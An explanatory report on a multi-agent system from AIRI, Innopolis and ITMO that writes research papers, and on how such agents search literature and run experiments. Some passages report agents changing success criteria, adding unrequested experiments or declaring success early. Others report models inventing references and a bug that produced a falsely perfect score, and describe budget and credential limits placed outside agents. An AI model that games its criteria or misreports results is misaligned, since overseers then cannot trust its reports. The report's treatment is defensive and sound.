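# The AI agent system for writing research papers built by AIRI, Innopolis University and ITMO

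## What the three institutes built

In April 2026 researchers from three Russian institutions, the research institute AIRI, Innopolis University and ITMO University, built a system of AI agents that does much of the work of producing a scientific paper. An agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that works towards a goal in repeated steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code runner. The system analyses existing literature, runs experiments on rented cloud servers and formats the results for publication. It has produced a paper on the Internet of Things (physical devices, such as sensors and meters, that exchange data over a network), reportedly doing 90% of the work.

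The system's name, individual developers, language models, computing resources and availability to outsiders remain unconfirmed. Without these details, the short description could fit quite different systems. An agent that runs experiments may have devised them and written all the code, or only launched scripts that a researcher had prepared. Its literature analysis could range from summarising papers that somebody chose to searching a whole field for an unanswered question.

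Systems with this aim are now fairly common. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists at least 36 that cover several or all phases of research, many of them labeled "multi-agent". Some write complete papers. Google's Co-Scientist generates and validates hypotheses, and ResearchTown uses agents to simulate a community of researchers. The Russian team therefore did not originate the idea of dividing research among agents, and anything distinctive about their system would have to be in its details or the quality of its output.

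### The institutions and their earlier ties

AIRI, the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, is based in Moscow. It reports having 266 employees and 36 scientific groups, and publishing 91 articles in 2024 at conferences graded A or A*, the top grades in a widely used ranking of computer-science conferences. Its general director, Ivan Oseledets, is also dean of the AI faculty at Moscow State University.

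In an interview with Склюев (2026), *Иван Оселедец*, Oseledets argued that Russia needs its own technology for building AI models because it can lose access to foreign ones. He put Russia a few months behind China, and China about half a year behind the United States, and thought Russia could catch up with China by the end of 2027. Oseledets runs an institute in this race, and he gave at least one of his other figures, a tenfold growth in the number of Russian specialists since 2021, as approximate. His point about access also applies to research agents, because a system of agents depends on its underlying language model, and a team that rents a foreign model can lose the whole system if the supplier withdraws. It is impossible to tell whether the April 2026 system has this weakness while its models are unknown.

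Innopolis University, in the purpose-built town of Innopolis near Kazan in Tatarstan, specialises in information technology. www1.ru (2025) reported that it has also taken on a state-backed digital research assistant. A team from the Institute for Artificial Intelligence at ITMO University in Saint Petersburg developed ChemCoScientist, an assistant for chemists, in 2025.

ITMO also has experience with agents outside science. In ITMO University's *Key solutions presented at AIMission*, Denis Nasonov, who heads the university's Industrial AI laboratory, describes a multi-agent system that develops AI software. He says it carries out the entire development cycle, assesses its own performance and addresses errors. The university's claim that the system can replace a whole team of developers is promotional, and no figures are given to support it. Still, an agent that conducts computer experiments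 also needs to write code, run it and repair it.

AIRI is the partner the other two institutes have in common. Since May 2025 it has had a joint laboratory with Innopolis University for multimodal generative AI, meaning models that process and produce images or sound as well as text. Researchers from AIRI, Innopolis University and a third organisation, Coframe, also won the MindGames Arena contest at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. According to wigner.hu, their model had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and beat much larger closed-source systems at games of alliance-building and detecting deception. The win shows that people at the two institutions were working together on language models and could get strong results from a small one, though skill at such games is not evidence of skill at research.

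The second joint laboratory, between AIRI and ITMO, is closer to this report's subject. It is on ITMO's Kronverksky campus and has staff from both institutions. ITMO's announcement of the laboratory doesn't include an opening date. Sergey Muravyov heads it on ITMO's side. Ilya Makarov, who leads AIRI's AI in Industry group, says the two institutions had already worked together on multi-agent systems for quite a while. Muravyov says one benefit for ITMO is access to powerful computing clusters.

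This laboratory is separate from the one ITMO opened with Sberbank's Centre for Practical Artificial Intelligence in October 2026, which CNews covered in *Сбербанк и Университет ИТМО займутся развитием технологий мультиагентного искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Both work on multi-agent AI, so they are easy to confuse.

### The plan for five agents

Much of the AIRI–ITMO programme has a commercial focus. One of its four research areas is search by meaning across text, images and audio. The university gives the example of a retailer that picks products to suit the weather, the season or a customer's previous purchases. Another area is how agents cooperate by negotiating, dividing tasks and adapting to one another in real time. A third, evolutionary optimisation, uses ideas from biology to improve the accuracy of agents' replies automatically. In a typical method of this type, a program keeps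 several versions of an agent's instructions, scores each on test tasks, discards the worst, makes small changes to the best and repeats.

The laboratory's remaining area is generating scientific knowledge, for which it plans a pipeline of five agents that work as a research team. One writes a literature review, another comes up with experiments, a third prepares the code to run them, a fourth presents the results in an article, and the last acts as a reviewer.

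The laboratory's researchers think existing agents can already write code for experiments and are good at prototyping, which means quickly drafting an experiment to see whether an idea is feasible. They consider reviewing harder, because a reviewer has to understand the author's idea, find subtle errors and judge the reasoning as well as the facts. ITMO University describes reviewing as still too hard for current language models, and the laboratory treats a full reviewer agent as a separate line of development. The announcement is undated, so "current" could refer to models that newer ones have since surpassed.

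Another reason to put effort into the reviewer is that evolutionary optimisation needs a score, and a scientific paper has no obvious one. A reliable reviewer agent could provide that score, which the same laboratory could then use to improve the other four agents. If the reviewer were unreliable, the process would favour agents that write whatever the reviewer happens to score highly.

Nothing confirms that the April 2026 system carries out this plan. ITMO's account of the laboratory does not mention the system, and without an opening date for the laboratory, it is unclear which came first. The resemblance between the plan and the system is weak evidence, because almost any system that produces papers has to deal with literature, experiments and writing. It is also unconfirmed whether the April system contains a reviewer agent.

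### One research question, stage by stage

The invented example below illustrates the basic concepts. It is unrelated to the paper that the Russian system produced.

Suppose a cold store has a battery-powered temperature sensor that transmits a reading every ten seconds, or 8,640 readings a day. Each transmission drains the battery. One way to reduce the drain is to run the same small prediction program on both the sensor and the server. The sensor then transmits only when the measured temperature differs from the predicted one by more than a set tolerance, say half a degree. When no reading arrives, the server treats the temperature as being within half a degree of the prediction. The research question is how much battery this saves, and how many faults in the cold store it causes the operator to miss.

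This is an ordinary Internet of Things problem: a physical device, a network and a limit on power. (Agents can also run on or alongside such devices. A conference paper of 2013, which *Agentic IoT* (2026) cites, already proposed moving from an internet of things to an "internet of agents". That is a separate idea from using agents to write a paper about sensors.)

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to produce text and code in reply to instructions. If given the question directly, it would probably produce a fluent answer. But the answer would be based on its training data, which may leave out recent work, and not on any new measurements. It might also cite papers that do not exist.

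An agent can do more because the model works in a loop. The model writes a request, such as a search for papers on sensors that transmit only when a prediction fails. An ordinary program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. This repeats until the model indicates that the task is complete. Finding documents and giving them to a model is called retrieval. In this example, the literature agent might find that the method is well known but that earlier tests concentrated on sudden faults, such as a broken compressor, and neglected slow ones, such as a leaking door seal. That gap becomes the topic of the study.

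The next agent has to design an experiment to address the gap. It needs temperature records from periods with known faults, several values of e to try, and something to compare the method with. If the method cuts transmissions to 5%, or 432 a day, comparing it with a sensor that transmits 8,640 times is not very informative about fault detection, since the second sensor has twenty times as many chances to catch a fault. A fairer comparison is with a plain sensor that transmits every 200 seconds, which also comes to 432 messages a day. An agent that overlooks this can still produce a tidy table of results, but they won't show whether the method catches faults better than simply transmitting less often.

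A coding agent then writes the program, runs it on a server, reads any error message and corrects the code. This process works well for crashes, which clearly show that something is wrong, but other mistakes produce no error message. For example, a program that tunes its predictions on the same days it later uses for the test will run normally and report results that are too good. A careful system therefore keeps an experiment log of the code, settings, data versions and outputs, so that a person can trace a reported result. The writing agent should take its numbers from that log, not from another agent's summary of it.

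The draft now goes to the reviewer agent. Every figure may match the log and every reference may be real, but the draft can still have a serious flaw: a sensor with a dead battery is also silent, so the server would treat its silence as normal. Nothing in the draft is false, so the reviewer has to think about the cold store itself to find the problem. An easy fix is for the sensor to send a short signal every hour to show that it is working, but this uses some battery power, and the experiments have to be run again to account for it. The AIRI–ITMO researchers mean this sort of objection when they call reviewing more than fact-checking.

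Together these agents form a multi-agent system, in which several agents with separate roles pass work to one another. The same language model can fill all five roles, with different instructions and tools for each. The orchestrator is the program or agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and decides when each is finished. It must also decide whether the reviewer's objection sends the work back to the experiments or only to the writer. A system that covers every stage from the reading to the finished paper is called an end-to-end research system.

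Two documented systems divide the same work differently. *FARS* (2026) describes a system with four stages: ideation, planning, experimentation and writing. Each stage has its own agent, and the agents coordinate through a shared workspace that holds the proposals, code, logs, results and manuscripts. The system has no review stage, but volunteers reviewed its papers afterwards. *ARIS* (2026) describes five workflows: idea discovery, a bridge to experiments, automatic review, paper writing and rebuttal (replying to a journal's or conference's reviewers). Each workflow leaves plain-text files in an agreed format for the next one.

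In both designs, agents hand over their work in written files. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and a file preserves earlier work that the model can no longer see. A person can also inspect the files later. Errors can still pass from one agent to the next, however. If the literature agent in the cold-store example misses the one paper that has already tested leaking door seals, the later agents will design, run and write up a study that adds nothing, even though each does its own job correctly.

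Dividing the work gives each agent a narrower task and less text to keep track of, and a reviewer that did not write the draft is less likely to overlook problems with its assumptions. But each handover can lose important information. A reviewer that runs on the same language model as the writer may also miss the same problems, which would make its review less useful than it appears.

People can intervene at any of these points. *ARIS* describes its system as automatic but notes that human involvement can significantly improve the final papers. In the cold store example, someone who knows the business might say at the outset that slow warming spoils more food than sudden breakdowns do. That one sentence would change the choice of data, the tolerance and the conclusion.

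## How research agents search and analyse the literature

Nobody has confirmed how the April 2026 system searches for papers, but documented systems show how the literature stage usually works.

A language model can answer questions about published research from memory, using only the parameters set in training. When it does, it writes references like any other text, by choosing words that are likely to follow one another. It can easily combine a real author, a plausible title and a well-known journal into a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) cites experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of their references, depending on the model and the date.

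Retrieval gives the model real titles, dates and passages to work from, but the model can still add a reference from memory or attach a claim to the wrong paper. The literature stage requires the model both to work from retrieved documents and to judge novelty. *AI for Auto-Research* lists tasks based on retrieved documents among those AI does best, but finds that even leading models fail to judge novelty reliably.

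### From a question to a list of papers

The cold-store question is a poor search query because relevant papers may not mention cold stores and may call the method "dual prediction" or "data reduction". A search agent therefore starts by rewriting the question in several ways.

*ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests literature search with 1,111 questions in computer science. The way its correct answers were compiled is a good model of a thorough search. For each question, a language model wrote ten queries, some broader, some narrower and some in different terminology. A program sent them to Google, arXiv (an archive where researchers post papers, often before peer review) and Semantic Scholar (a free index of academic papers), and kept the top ten results for each query.

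Search engines rank results mainly by keywords or by meaning. Keyword ranking favours papers that share words with the query. Ranking by meaning converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects have similar numbers. Many systems combine the two and then use a language model to reorder the top results.

The same paper often turns up as a first draft, a revised draft and a journal article. A program can merge these copies by comparing their DOIs (permanent codes that publishers assign to papers) or their archive numbers. If it misses a match, the agent may count one experiment as two and report that independent studies agree.

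Research agents then expand the search through citations, following a good paper's references to earlier work and finding later papers that cite it. These links can also lead to work that uses different terms for the same thing. Pan and colleagues followed them for up to two steps, and language models then scored every candidate from 0 to 2 based on its title and abstract. Three experts rescored 450 of these judgments and agreed with 84%.

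### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a search has worked:

- recall = relevant papers found ÷ all relevant papers
- precision = relevant papers found ÷ all papers found

Suppose 20 papers are relevant to the cold-store question, and the agent returns 30 papers, including 12 of the relevant ones. Its recall is 12/20, or 60%, and its precision is 12/30, or 40%.

Low recall makes old ideas look new, for example if the earlier test of leaking door seals is among the eight missing papers. Low precision weakens the agent's argument for its study. Some of the 18 irrelevant papers might use prediction to schedule factory repairs, and an agent that takes an error rate from one of them will justify its study with a number about a different problem.

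On ScholarQuest, typing the question unchanged into Google Scholar found 9.6% of the relevant papers, and a single search by meaning found 29.3%. The best complete search system, the agent described in *PaperScout* (2026), found 35.2%. It decides at each step whether to search again or follow a paper's references. Stronger general models do better. On a carefully checked subset of 100 questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol found 64.8% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 41.5%.

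Even 64.8% recall is low for checking novelty. If only one earlier paper had the same idea, and it is as easy to find as the other relevant papers, the search will miss it about a third of the time. Most of GPT-5.6-Sol's lead also came from collecting more candidate papers, about 1,095 per question against 419 for Gemini. Within the top 50 results, GPT-5.6-Sol found 33.4% of the relevant papers and Gemini found 29.6%, so an agent that reads only those results would lose most of the advantage.

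Search agents have particular trouble with exclusions. Pan and colleagues tested three agents on a question that asked for papers on remote replication but not local replication (two ways of copying data). All three treated the excluded phrase as something to search for, and none found any of the eight correct papers. GPT-5.6-Sol's recall was 81.7% on questions tied to a particular task or dataset, but 40.5% on questions with limits of this sort. This is a problem for novelty checks, which often depend on such distinctions, for instance between slow and sudden faults.

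Longer searches find more of the relevant papers but also return many irrelevant ones. Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, tried to recover the reference lists of 250 computer-science papers. Plain keyword search found at most about 15% of the references, while adding citation expansion raised recall above 80%. But reaching 80% meant returning around 10,000 papers. In the first 1,000, their best version found 51.9% of the references with a precision of 1.9%, or about 19 correct papers. Their system also had the full text of the finished paper, which an agent wouldn't have at the start of a project.

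The true precision is probably higher, because human reference lists are an imperfect standard. A language model used as a judge rated only 51% of the human references as at least moderately relevant, against 86–88% of the papers in the best automated lists. People cite software and classic papers for good reasons, but they were also about 2.5 times as likely as the best automated rankers to cite themselves or a direct collaborator. The judge's ratings may also be biased, because it was given only the title and abstract of each cited paper and may have underrated those whose useful content is in the main text.

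### From papers to a gap

Once it has a list of papers, the agent opens those it can access. *PaperScout* names paywalls as a limit on its agent's coverage. An agent that can't get past a paywall has only the abstract, which may give the main result without its conditions. The agent should record each paper's claims with their source and conditions, for example that a method caught 95% of compressor failures in two weeks of readings from one warehouse. Without the conditions, two papers can seem to contradict each other when they only tested different things.

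The agent can then arrange the claims in a grid, with a row for each paper and a column for each type of fault. An empty column suggests a gap in the literature, but the search may have missed relevant papers, or researchers may have decided the problem wasn't worth studying.

To check whether an idea is new, a system searches the literature again, this time for the idea itself. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) points out that earlier systems searched with keywords from the idea and could easily miss a paper that used other words. Its Idea Novelty Checker splits an idea into parts, such as its purpose and mechanism. According to *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), the checker filters the literature by meaning down to 100 papers, and a language model then picks the ten closest for comparison. The checker's verdicts agreed with experts' more often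 than those of two earlier systems, AI Scientist and AI Researcher.

Google's Co-Scientist, by contrast, first reviews hypotheses from the model's memory and discards those that don't seem new. It searches the literature only for the rest. This reduces the number of searches, but the system can mistakenly discard a new idea without checking it against the literature.

Failures in the other direction are better documented. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of the ideas in 50 AI-generated research documents. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased or borrowed heavily from existing work, and the original papers' authors confirmed the matches. None of these documents acknowledged its source, and automated plagiarism detectors were poor at catching such copying. Earlier studies had asked experts how novel such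 ideas seemed, which is an easier test to pass. The documents date from early 2025 or before, so the rate may have changed.

### FlowSearch: revising the plan

*FlowSearch* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that changes its plan as results come in, so it does not have to work out everything it needs to search for at the start. The plan is a graph of tasks, each of which is to search for something, solve a problem or answer a question. An arrow between two tasks shows that one needs the result of the other.

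A planner starts with the user's question and adds smaller questions until it has no more to add. A collector then finds every task whose inputs are ready and gives each one to an agent with tools such as a web browser, a document reader and a code runner. Tasks that don't depend on one another run at the same time. Each agent passes on a summary of its result so that later agents don't have too much text to process. After each round, a refiner adds, removes or rewrites tasks and the dependencies between them.

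In the cold-store example, the planner might start with one search on saving battery power and another on refrigeration faults. If the battery search turns up the term "dual prediction", the refiner can add a search for it, which a fixed plan would not allow.

How much the graph helps depends on whether a job's tasks can run in parallel. One test question asked for the latest year shown in an image from the first source cited in the August 2023 version of the artist Carl Nebel's Wikipedia page. FlowSearch had to find that version, extract the link, open it, download the image, read the text in it and pick out the year. Each step depended on the one before, so none could run in parallel. For a report on recent AI scientist systems, FlowSearch ran three tasks at once, then three more, and finished within ten minutes.

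FlowSearch with OpenAI's o4-mini model scored 76.96% on GAIA, a benchmark of general questions that require browsing and other tools. MiroFlow scored 74.5%, Manus 73.3% and OpenAI's Deep Research 67.36%. The same FlowSearch setup scored 77.9% on questions about the literature on drug targets, against 60.1% for OriGene, a specialised biomedical agent. Newer models have since overtaken systems of this generation, so the comparisons within FlowSearch are now more useful than its rank.

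On GAIA, o4-mini alone scored 16.97%, while Hu and colleagues' system scored 55.76% with an ordinary step-by-step plan. Replacing that plan with a graph raised the score to 61.82%, and letting the refiner change the graph raised it to 76.96%. Hu and colleagues stress the gap between the full system and o4-mini alone and credit the structured plan for it, but most of the gap came from having tools and any plan at all. Revising the plan also helped more than drawing it as a graph. Unlike a literature review, a GAIA question has one short answer that a program can check, and Hu and colleagues presented their AI scientist report as an example without scoring it.

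### DiffResearch: a faster model

Repeated planning and writing take time. In November 2026, ITMO announced DiffResearch, a system intended to reduce that time. *Петербургские ученые научились ускорять ИИ-системы глубокого поиска в шесть раз* (ComNews, 2026) describes it as the first Russian deep research system (a system that gathers many sources and writes a long report with citations) to use a diffusion language model. Its creators, Gazzaev, Gavrilov and colleagues (*DiffResearch*, 2026), include Sergey Muravyov, ITMO's head of the joint laboratory with AIRI, but nothing confirms a link between DiffResearch and the April system.

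Most language models write from left to right, one word or piece of a word at a time. A diffusion model starts with a rough version of a whole passage and improves many parts at once, over several rounds. This can be much faster, and the model can still change an early word in a later round.

DiffResearch uses nine agents for jobs such as rewriting the question, planning the report, filtering out irrelevant papers and judging the draft. An ordinary program searches for papers and merges duplicates by DOI or archive number. The planner writes an outline with a list of concepts to cover, and the writer drafts the report from that outline and the retrieved papers.

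To measure the effect of the model alone, Gazzaev and colleagues ran the same system twice, once with a diffusion model and once with a conventional model of comparable size, on 100 research tasks from 22 fields. The average time fell from 71.45 to 11.89 seconds. Planning dropped from 39.3 seconds to 3.7, and writing from 59.8 to 5.1. (The stages add up to more than the total because the writing average leaves out runs that never got that far.)

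This is a careful comparison, but the jobs were small. According to ComNews, a deep research report usually takes 15 to 30 minutes, while these runs took about a minute even with the slower model. Each run used four search queries and kept two results per query, so a report could draw on about eight papers. Retrieval took four to five seconds with either model, out of a total of 71 seconds with the slower model and 12 with the faster one. Because the faster model doesn't shorten retrieval, a system that reads hundreds of papers would probably gain less than sixfold.

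DiffResearch can also pull search queries from the model's unfinished draft. In a separate test, this cut the typical time for preparing queries from 485 to 243 milliseconds but did not change the total time, although ComNews presents it as a further advantage.

The diffusion version's reports seemed to be as good as the conventional version's. Another language model graded them for coverage, insight, readability and how well they followed instructions, and gave both versions 0.390 out of 1. The grading did not check whether the sources supported the text. The diffusion version included fewer citations, averaging 6.7 per English report against 10.1 for the conventional version, and 3.3 per Chinese report against 8.5.

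Gazzaev and colleagues also checked ten reports by hand, without knowing which model had written which. Of 50 important claims, the retrieved evidence fully supported 14, partly supported 10 and did not establish the other 26. They attribute this mainly to retrieval, which returned off-topic papers or records with no usable text, and partly to the writer sometimes going beyond its evidence. Ten reports are too few to compare the models, but enough to show that a good grade is weak evidence that a report's claims are supported. The public ranking uses the same grading method, so the same caution applies to its results, in which a version with a stronger diffusion model scored 48.03, ahead of OpenAI's Deep Research at 46.45.

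### Invented and misattributed references

A reference can fail because the cited paper does not exist, the reference gets its details wrong, or the paper doesn't say what the text claims. *MuninAI* (2026) draws on earlier work that treats whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim as separate questions. Most available figures are about whether sources exist, which is far easier to check.

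Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some real references always fail to match a database, so they took the failure rate from before chatbots as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimate that four large collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. By August of that year, invented references made up 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, an archive for social science and law. Most of the affected papers had only a few, which suggests that authors accepted a model's list without checking every item. Journals don't reliably catch them either. In a sample of biology preprints, 85.3% of the invented references were still there in the published versions.

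Fabricated references have continued to become more common. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) cites an audit in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in 1 in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with such references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. These studies can't prove that a model invented any particular reference, since people also fabricate them.

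The closest measurements for agents concern web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) counted an address as invented if it was dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Deep research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for models with a simple search function. The test included only two agents, and their rates differed widely (13.3% for Google's and 3.5% for OpenAI's), so the average is weak evidence about agents in general.

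Small error rates add up over a reference list. If a paper has 40 references and each independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, which is close to the SSRN rate, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. At arXiv's rate of 0.39%, it is about 14%. Real errors are not independent, however. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 invented references in 14 computing-education papers, including seven in one paper. When errors cluster like this, fewer papers have errors than the formula predicts, but those that do have more of them.

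A checking program looks up each reference in databases such as Crossref or OpenAlex and compares the title, authors, year and DOI. Badalova and Mayr tested five such tools on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
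| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference but flagged half of the correct ones. It would raise about 20 false alarms for a person to check in the 40-reference paper above, which would have about one faulty reference on average. Many false alarms come from gaps in the databases or errors in extracting the reference list from a PDF.

An agent can also run the checks while it writes. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests web addresses, and the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three. In an earlier trial, a smaller model called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, in some cases for up to 14 rounds. A safer method is for the model to cite a retrieved paper by a short tag and for an ordinary program to fill in the rest of the reference. *MuninAI* uses tagged references partly because models get DOIs wrong more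 often than any other part of a reference.

These checks don't catch a real paper cited for something it doesn't show. In the ten DiffResearch reports, 35 of 76 citations did not fully support the sentence next to them, which a database lookup can't detect. Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* that a reviewer agent that sees only the draft can't detect it either. A person or program has to open the source and compare it with the claim.

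## How research agents run experiments on cloud servers

The April 2026 system runs its experiments on rented cloud servers, but nobody has published how it does this. Other systems that have been documented all follow roughly the same steps. They turn a hypothesis into a plan, write code, send it to a remote machine, fix what breaks, save the results and choose what to try next.

### From a hypothesis to a plan

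A hypothesis has to be specific enough for an experiment to contradict it. For the cold store, the hypothesis could be that a sensor that transmits only when its prediction is wrong detects more leaking door seals than a plain sensor that sends the same number of messages, 432 a day. The plain sensor is the baseline, the method that the new one has to beat. The agent also needs a metric, such as the share of known faults that the operator hears about within an hour. The agent should count false alarms too, because a sensor could score perfectly on that metric by raising the alarm constantly.

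The agent then divides its data into three parts. The program learns from the training data, and the agent compares versions of the program on the validation data and uses the test data once, at the end. Splitting the data at random would be a mistake, because two readings taken ten seconds apart are almost identical, and a program that has seen one in training has practically seen the other. Using separate weeks for each part is safer, and using separate warehouses is safer still. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe an end-to-end system for machine-learning research in *The AI Scientist-v2*. When they inspected the code behind one of the system's papers, they found that about 57% of the data overlapped between training and test.

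The plan should also stay fixed once results come in. *FARS* warns that an agent with a long plan may add unrequested experiments, change the criteria for success or declare success based on incomplete results. Its system goes on to detailed analysis only if the main experiment supports the idea, and it keeps negative outcomes as results.

Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Scientist World*, had agents convert 1,000 machine-learning papers into research tasks. Each task has written rules that state the question, the metric, the allowed kinds of change and the forbidden shortcuts. The scoring program reads a method's output and never calls its code, so the method can't influence its own score. To save money, the agents could shrink the data or the model, but not change the procedure. They also had to check that a crude baseline didn't already solve the smaller task, because then no method could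 show an advantage.

### Sending the job to a remote machine

Training a neural network usually takes GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing in AI, and few researchers own many of them. Some teams rent whole machines by the hour, and others reserve part of a shared cluster. An agent can reach rented GPUs through a cloud provider's programming interface or through SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote computer. *AgentJet* (2026) supports both methods.

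To set up software for the remote machine, the agent in Lu and colleagues' system lists the required packages in two files. A separate program then installs them in a container, a sealed environment that holds everything the experiment needs. Later jobs reuse the same container, which saves time and prevents changes in software versions from affecting the results.

To start an experiment, the agent submits a job, which is a short request with the command to run, the folder to use, the number of processors and a time limit. The agent then pauses. When the job ends, the system wakes the agent with the output and any error messages. During long jobs, the system also wakes it at intervals with the latest output so that the agent can cancel a run that is plainly broken. Quick trials run on separate machines with a one-hour limit.

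Most of an experiment's time and money goes to computing. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day campaign in which agents tried to improve a language model. A typical turn of agent work took 4 seconds, a training job 1.6 hours and a full evaluation 26 minutes. The campaign used 3,086 GPU-hours, worth about $10,800 at $3.49 an hour. The agents' own use of language models made up 9% of the $11,800 total. The agents reached a score of about 60 after spending $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000 more.

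Small experiments need far less GPU time. The median paper in *Scientist World* took 76 jobs to convert but only 0.4 GPU-hours. Experiments on most Internet of Things data would probably need closer to this amount than to what the *Athanor* campaign used.

An ordinary program can manage the jobs instead of a language model. In *AlphaLab* (2026), a Python program writes the job scripts, submits them to Slurm (a widely used scheduler for clusters), monitors them and gives each freed GPU to the next experiment in line. Language models choose the experiments and write their code. This division is sensible because queuing jobs requires no judgment and an ordinary program does it the same way every time.

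### Limits on money, credentials and network access

An agent that can rent machines can spend money unsupervised, so Lu and colleagues enforce the budget outside the agent instead of relying on an instruction to be careful. A separate program checks every request against the remaining GPU-hours, the number of GPUs in use, the permitted types of machine and the time limit, and refuses any that don't fit. Each paper had a limit of 70 GPU-hours.

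*Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), a test of agents that order experiments from a simulated or real laboratory, charges only for successful jobs. If an agent resubmits its latest batch, the system returns the existing job, so an agent that loses its connection and tries again isn't charged twice for the same experiment.

Credentials are the passwords and keys that give access to servers and data. An agent with a key to a whole cloud account could delete other people's files by mistake, and a thief could use the key to rent hundreds of machines. The usual safeguard is least privilege, which means giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) separates a system's operations from the agents allowed to use them, so a designer could let the writing agent read results but not launch jobs. *Agent Stack for ML Training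 Lifecycle* (2026) describes a commercial system in which training jobs can read production data but not alter it, the language models never receive members' data, and an engineer must approve any model before it is used.

Keys can also leak through the experiment log. A script may print its settings, including keys, to a log that the team later publishes with the paper. Lu and colleagues' system deletes anything that looks like a credential from its records and prevents agents from publishing code themselves.

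Network access is harder to restrict, because an agent needs it to download packages and data. But code with an open connection can fetch the published answers to a test, send private data elsewhere or install a malicious package. One compromise is to allow the connection during installation and cut it off during the experiment. *Autonomous Science Bench* uses a stricter setup to mark submissions, running the code without access to the network, files, the correct answers, the clock or any source of randomness, so it should give the same result every time.

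### Errors and the experiment log

Systems limit how many times an agent can repair and resubmit a crashed job, since it could otherwise keep retrying a hopeless experiment indefinitely. *AlphaLab* allows two repairs.

Some bugs produce falsely good scores instead of a crash. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes one from a competition to predict which of two chatbots people would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. The metric was log loss, which penalises confident wrong answers and is zero for perfect predictions. The agent's code gave the scoring function the names of the three outcomes instead of the numbers 0, 1 and 2 it expected, which produced a score of 0.0. The search then treated an unremarkable model as its best. No later model can beat a perfect score, so one such bug can prevent the search from ever replacing that model. The system in *AIRA_2* therefore does not let the agent do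 the scoring.

To find this kind of error later, a person needs the experiment log. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) store the code, plan, results, error messages and comments on the plots for every run, along with the decisions about which runs to continue. The log should include failures, because otherwise a reader couldn't tell how many attempts a good result took. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a ten-week programme of about 150 jobs in which the agent removed rejected changes from its working code but kept them in the log.

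### Choosing the next experiment

The first version of The AI Scientist starts from human-written code, plans up to five experiments and runs them in order. Each experiment has a two-hour limit and can be repaired up to four times. Earlier results can influence later steps, but the system doesn't return to an earlier version to try a different route.

Version 2 writes its own starting code and uses tree search. Each node in the tree is one version of the experiment, together with its results. New versions branch from old ones, and the more promising nodes get more branches. In simplified form:

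```
start = several first drafts, written from the research idea

for stage in [prototype, tuning, main experiments, ablations]:
    tree = start
    test any node in tree that has not yet run

    while the stage has nodes left and its stopping rule is unmet:
        for several new nodes at once:
            with a preset probability:
                parent = a node marked "buggy"
                child  = parent's code, repaired using the saved error
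            otherwise:
                parent = the most promising "non-buggy" node
                child  = parent's code, changed to suit the stage
            test child and attach it to parent

    best = the node that a language model judges strongest
    rerun best with new random seeds; save the mean and spread
    start = [best]

to test a node:
    run its code for at most one hour
    if it crashes:
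        mark it "buggy" and save the error
    else:
        show its plots to a model that can read images
        if the model finds a fault: mark it "buggy", save the comments
        else: mark it "non-buggy"
```

Tuning means adjusting settings such as how quickly a program learns. An ablation removes one part of a method to see whether that part mattered. A random seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, so repeating an experiment with a new seed changes those choices.

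In the 2025 version, the prototype stage can use up to 21 nodes and the other three stages up to 12 each, for a total of 57. If every node took its full hour, running them one at a time would take more than two days. The limit for producing the whole paper is 15 hours, so the system depends on running several nodes at once.

For the cold store, the first drafts might be a program with a tolerance of half a degree, one with a tolerance of a quarter of a degree, and one that also uses the time the door was last opened. If the door program crashes, the system can repair it while branching new versions from the better of the other two. If those versions bring no improvement, the system can return to the door program, which is still in the tree. With a fixed sequence of steps, it would have had to choose one of the three drafts.

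One weakness of the design is that "buggy" covers both a crash and a missing label on a plot, so the system can spend a run fixing a plot. Another is that it chooses between nodes largely on the basis of single runs. The instructions tell the model never to criticise "the lack of statistical rigor because we'll take care of that later", but the reruns meant to address this happen at the end of each stage, after the system has chosen the winning node.

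*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks to test whether tree search is better than simpler methods. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same tools for editing and running code, so they differed mainly in how they chose what to try next. Each agent attempted every task three times, with 100 steps per attempt, for a total of 324 runs.

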